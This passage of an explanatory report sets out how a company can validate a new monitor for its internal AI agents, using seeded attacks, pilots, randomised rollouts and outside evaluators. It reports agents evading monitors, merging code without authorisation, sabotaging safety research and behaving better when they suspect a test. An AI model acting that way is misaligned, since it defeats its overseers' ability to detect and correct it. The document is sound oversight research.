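### 5. Send seeded attacks through the whole chain

A seeded attack is an artificial one that the company slips into the normal stream, so that monitors and reviewers handle it like any other run. To estimate a detection rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, the company needs about this many:

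*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

For a margin of 5 points, that is 246 attacks if the true rate is 80%, and 385 in the worst case, when it is 50%. The company doesn't know the rate in advance, so it plans for 385. Both monitors score the same attacks:

| Invented example | Share of seeded attacks |
|---|---:|
| Both monitors flag | 62% |
| Only the new monitor flags | 18% |
| Only the old monitor flags | 8% |
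| Neither flags | 12% |

The new monitor catches 80% of attacks and the old one catches 70%. The 95% range for the difference is 5 to 15 percentage points. If each monitor had scored a separate set of 385 attacks, the range would be about 4 to 16 points.

An attack that both monitors flag goes to two reviewers, each of whom sees a different monitor's report. Comparing their decisions catches the problem described earlier, in which a better monitor produces reports that reviewers find harder to use. The new monitor sends 308 attacks to reviewers, and if they stop 90% of those, the margin of error is about 3 points. The company should add some harmless cases that look like attacks, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by stopping everything.

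#### What the 5-point margin leaves out

The formula assumes independent attacks. If the company writes 77 attacks and makes five variants of each, a monitor that misses one variant will often miss the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants, 385 attacks provide about as much information as 128 independent ones, and the worst-case margin grows from 5 points to nearly 9.

UK AISI generated attacks in different ways and found that the choice of attacks can matter much more than their number. It also says that showing synthetic attacks are representative of real ones is an unsolved problem. The company should therefore generate attacks with several methods and report each method's result separately, because an average would depend on how much weight each method gets, which is arbitrary.

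Reviewers will probably also be more alert than usual during the test, because they see attacks more often. At ten seeded attacks a day, the test takes 39 days, and more than one alarm in ten is a seeded attack. Normally, about one alarm in 350 is a real attack. Seeding two a day would be more realistic but would take more than six months.

The seeded attacks must be harmless and use dummy passwords and files. Reviewers should know that the company seeds attacks, but not which cases are seeded. They should find out whether a case was seeded as soon as they have decided on it, before anyone starts a real emergency response.

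#### GovAI's reporting proposals

GovAI wants companies that monitor their internal agents to report four numbers: the share of agent output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also wants companies to make their synthetic attacks realistic.

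Multiplying the first three gives the share of attacks that the whole chain catches. If a company monitors 95% of its agents' output, 80% of the attacks in that output reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of the attacks they see, the chain catches 68% of all attacks. This assumes that attacks are equally common in monitored and unmonitored settings, so the estimate is too optimistic if an agent looks for unmonitored ones. The delay determines how many attacks are caught early enough to prevent harm.

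### 6. Run a small paired pilot

In the pilot, agents do each task twice in separate copies of the code, once under each monitor, while reviewers answer the alarms. The company counts the tasks that agents complete under one monitor but not the other. Vasudev and colleagues recommend about 50 tasks for a similar comparison between a monitor and no monitor.

The company should draw all 50 tasks from the disagreements found in shadow mode, because the two monitors would disagree on only about two of 50 random tasks. Suppose agents complete 12 of the tasks only under the old monitor and 7 only under the new one. The success rate on these tasks is then 10 percentage points lower under the new monitor, with a 95% range from a fall of 27 points to a gain of 7. Since disagreements make up 4% of runs, the effect on the overall success rate lies between a fall of 1.1 points and a gain of 0.3.

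Even this small pilot can therefore rule out a 2-point fall caused by the interruptions themselves. The scaling is rough, because an agent may take a different path on its second attempt and not trigger the same alarm. The experience of Vasudev and colleagues also suggests that a pilot is more useful for stopping a bad rollout than for forecasting a benefit.

A third copy with no monitor would let the company check for net harm using the break-even rule. Comparing two monitors can't reveal net harm, because both might be worse than none. The pilot misses any effect on runs that neither monitor interrupts. For example, the new monitor might slow every command or overload the reviewers, or employees might stop delegating certain tasks.

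### 7. Roll out in randomised stages

To measure those wider effects, the company lets the new monitor act for a random group while everyone else keeps the old one. It then has to show that success hasn't fallen by more than 2 points. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough. With 1,000 runs in each group and an observed fall of 1 point, the difference wouldn't be significant, but the 95% range would run from a fall of 5 points to a gain of 3, so a serious loss would still be possible.

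The number of runs needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (margin − true fall)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates under the two monitors. The 1.96 sets a 2.5% limit on the chance of approving a monitor that lowers success by 2 percentage points. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of approving one that doesn't lower success. With both success rates at 70%, each group needs 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.02², or about 8,240 runs.

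| Invented example | Total runs | Days at 2,000 runs a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Randomise runs, no true fall | 16,500 | 8 |
| Randomise runs, true fall of 1 point | 66,500 | 33 |
| Randomise 400 employees, no true fall | 27,800 | 14 |
| Randomise 100 teams, no true fall | Out of reach | – |

The margin also has to be small enough for the monitor to exceed. A monitor that interrupts 0.2% of runs can't cause a 2-point fall through interruptions alone, even if every interrupted task fails. It would pass this test however badly its interventions worked, so the company would have to rely on the pilot to judge them.

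#### What to randomise

Randomly assigning each run to the old or new monitor needs the least data, but it can cause interference, where one group's treatment affects the other group's results. An employee whose run is paused by the new monitor could restart it and get the old one. Agents in different groups might edit the same code. If the two groups share reviewers and the new monitor raises more alarms, reviews slow down for both groups, so the comparison understates the delay the new monitor causes.

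Larger units reduce interference, but they contain less independent information. Runs by the same person tend to resemble one another, as do runs by the same team. If *m* is the number of runs in each unit and ρ is the correlation between them, the required number of runs grows by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The last two rows of the table assume that ρ is 0.01. As the trial continues, *m* grows too, so the trial never provides more information than (number of units)/ρ independent runs would. With 100 teams, the limit is 10,000 runs, below the 16,500 needed, however long the trial lasts. The company could reduce the problem by adjusting for each team's past success rate. It could also have every team alternate between the monitors in a random order, but habits formed under one monitor might carry over to the next period.

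Randomising employees is a reasonable compromise for this company. The company should randomly assign separate reviewers to each group and use the same monitor for agents that work together. Some interference through shared code will remain.

#### Stages and the rollback rule

The company first tries the new monitor with 20 employees for three days, which gives about 300 runs. That is far too few to detect a 2-point fall but enough to detect a 10-point fall, which would be about 3.5 times the standard error. If nothing goes wrong, half of the employees use the new monitor for the next two weeks.

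The rollback rule specifies when to return to the old monitor and who can order it. The company might roll back if success in the new group falls 10 points below the rest, if the wait for a reviewer doubles, or if the new monitor misses a seeded attack that the company regards as catastrophic. It can check these conditions daily, because an unnecessary rollback does little harm beyond the delay. But it should wait until the planned end of the trial to decide whether to keep the new monitor, since stopping as soon as the results look good would make it easier for a bad monitor to pass.

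If agents complete 70.1% of tasks under the old monitor and 69.6% under the new one, the range for the change in success runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.9, and the new monitor passes. But small losses can add up over repeated upgrades. Five upgrades that each reduce success by 1.5 points reduce it by 7.5 points in total, even though each loss is within the margin. The company should also compare each new monitor with a fixed reference monitor from several versions ago.

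#### Why real attacks can't settle it

About six harmful runs would occur during the two-week trial, three in each group. The company would need about 290 harmful runs in each group to have the same 80% chance of telling a monitor that catches 80% of attacks from one that catches 70%. At two harmful runs every five days, that would take four years, even if the company eventually discovered every attack. The company is also least likely to discover the attacks that the monitor misses, so both measured detection rates would be too high.

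More common misbehaviour is easier to study. Around 2% of the coding sessions that Zhang examined contained severe monitor evasion, including merging code without authorisation. At that rate, the company would see 40 cases a day and could collect 580 in about two weeks, if people could identify them independently of both monitors. A monitor that catches unauthorised merges may still miss sabotage, so these cases can't replace the seeded attacks.

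### 8. Keep auditing, and repeat after changes

After the rollout, the company continues to seed two attacks a day. A month's 60 attacks can reveal a drop in the detection rate from 80% to 60%, but not a drop to 75%. Random audits of unflagged runs can put an upper limit on the number of missed attacks, within the bounds worked out earlier.

The company also needs ways to find problems that don't depend on the monitor's score. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened, and then asking whether the model caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain misbehaviour by OpenAI's own standards. This method can find failures that annoy or upset people, but it would probably miss sabotage that nobody notices.

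Any change in the chain makes some earlier results out of date. A new threshold or monitor version requires another gate test, a period in shadow mode and more seeded attacks. If the company replaces the agent's model, it should repeat the sandbox tests and the pilot, because an intervention that helped one agent can harm another. A new alarm display or new reviewers require another round of seeded attacks. Large changes to any of these justify another randomised rollout.

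Detection can also weaken when the agent changes, even if the monitor stays the same. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in pre-release tests of models that several properties needed to monitor AI systems are weakening. A monitor that passed validation with last year's agent may therefore fail with a newer one.

### Acting on either alarm

The company could avoid choosing by keeping both monitors and pausing a run when either raises an alarm. In the example, the pair catches 88% of seeded attacks, eight points more than the new monitor alone, but flags 140 runs a day instead of 100. Over a month, that means catching one more attack and raising about 1,250 more false alarms.

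That assumes the reviewers can read all 140. If they read only 100, chosen at random, and release the rest, the pair catches 88% × 100/140, or 63%, which is worse than either monitor alone. The company could raise both thresholds until the total is back to 100, but it would then have to measure detection again.

Using both monitors also hides how well each one works. If the new monitor started missing half of the attacks it used to catch, its own detection rate would fall from 80% to 40%, but the pair's would fall only from 88% to 79%. A live trial of the pair against the old monitor shows the effect of adding the new monitor, not of replacing the old one. If the company later retired the old monitor, it would no longer catch attacks that the new one misses. The company should therefore score both monitors separately on every seeded attack and record which one raised each alarm first.

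### Tests that models may recognise

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment, so a sandbox can make both the agent and its monitor look safer than they are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. It also examined whether the models could tell evaluation from deployment, and how inclined they were to do so. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats awareness of evaluation as a threat to external validity, which is how well test results carry over to real use.

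The monitor may have the same problem if it is a language model. Synthetic transcripts often have telltale features, such as an unusually tidy set of files. A monitor that associates those features with attacks will catch a larger share of seeded attacks than of real ones.

A company can check whether its test runs are realistic by asking a separate model to tell them apart from real ones. If the model can, the agent or the monitor probably could too. Failure is only weak reassurance, because a more capable model might notice something this one missed. The company can also compare how often common misbehaviour occurs in each setting. If agents merged code without permission in 2% of real runs but almost never in the sandbox, the sandbox results would be suspect.

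The randomised rollout largely avoids the problem because its tasks are real. But real attacks are too rare to measure, so evidence about detection still comes mainly from artificial attacks.

### A control group with weaker protection

By the time of the rollout, tests with seeded attacks suggest that the new monitor catches more than the old one, but half of the company's runs stay under the old one. An attack could harm people who never agreed to take part in a trial, such as customers whose data an agent can read.

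In the example, the control group would face about three attacks in two weeks. If the new monitor would stop 10 percentage points more of them, leaving the control group on the old monitor lets through about 0.3 more attacks on average. Keeping everyone on the old monitor for those two weeks would let through about 0.6 more, so the trial is less risky than waiting. It is riskier than switching everyone at once only if the new monitor really is better in use, which the company doesn't yet know. A staged rollout would leave some people on the old monitor anyway, and choosing them at random adds no risk.

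This argument is weaker where a single attack could be disastrous. The company should not randomise agents with access to customer data or its most sensitive systems. It should run both monitors on them and act on an alarm from either, so that oversight of these agents is no weaker than before the trial. But the trial's results may then not apply to these agents, which matter most.

No group needs to go without a monitor. The company can estimate net harm in the pilot, where agents work on copies.

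### Outside evaluators

A company that tests its own monitor has an interest in the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. For internal monitoring, the evaluators would check whether monitors cover the important activity, reliably flag harmful behaviour, and pass their flags to people who handle them properly.

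METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. These assessments show that outsiders can find real flaws quickly, but both were too brief and narrow to establish how well either company's monitoring works overall.

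A longer evaluation has begun. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an agreement for six people from Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, to spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

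monika_j and Hobbhahn propose six claims about monitoring that an evaluator inside a company could test. The proposal concerns whether the company would notice an agent that subverted its monitor and would disclose the incident properly, and it deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking. Besides coverage and capability, described earlier, the claims include trust, meaning that the company can rely on the monitors themselves. Trust matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which might share the agent's faults.

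Both proposals therefore match the fourth and fifth steps well, but neither covers how an intervention affects honest work. An evaluator with employee-like access could also ask for the pilot and rollout results.

Published figures have a similar gap. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their after-the-fact monitoring. The effectiveness figures it describes don't show how often a live alarm is false or how much legitimate work an alarm stops, so outsiders can't use them to tell whether an upgrade helped.

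### Cost, speed and secrecy

The most obvious objection is the amount of work. In the example, reviewers check about 580 alarms from the seeded attacks and another 280 disagreements from shadow mode. At ten minutes each, that is 143 hours, or about 18 working days. Building the sandbox and copying the tasks would probably take more work, but the company can reuse both for the next upgrade. Charnock and colleagues accept that outside assessments take time away from other work, and suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to limit the burden. A company with a few low-risk agents could reasonably stop after shadow mode and a small set of seeded attacks.

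The objection that this takes too long is harder to answer. Even if the sandbox tests, shadow mode and the pilot all take place during the 39 days of seeded attacks, the plan lasts about eight weeks. A company that changes its agent's model every two months would finish testing just as the results went out of date. It can shorten the plan by keeping seeded attacks and a small randomised group running permanently, so that they are already in place for each upgrade. If the old monitor is known to miss certain attacks, the company should add the new monitor beside it immediately, accept the extra false alarms, and test later whether to retire the old one.

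This only partly answers the objection, because some changes will come too fast for any trial to keep up. The company then has to choose between delaying the new model and running it under a monitor it has only partly tested. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on such decisions, or if evaluators lack access and resources.

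A company may fear that evaluators will see valuable research or uncover something embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would state whether any removal affected their conclusions.

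Publishing a monitor's weaknesses may also help people or agents evade it. This is a good reason to keep the seeded attacks and exact thresholds private, especially since published attacks could end up in the training data of future models. It is a weaker reason to withhold totals, such as the share of seeded attacks that reviewers stopped, because an attacker learns little from them unless the company also reveals which kinds of attack got through.
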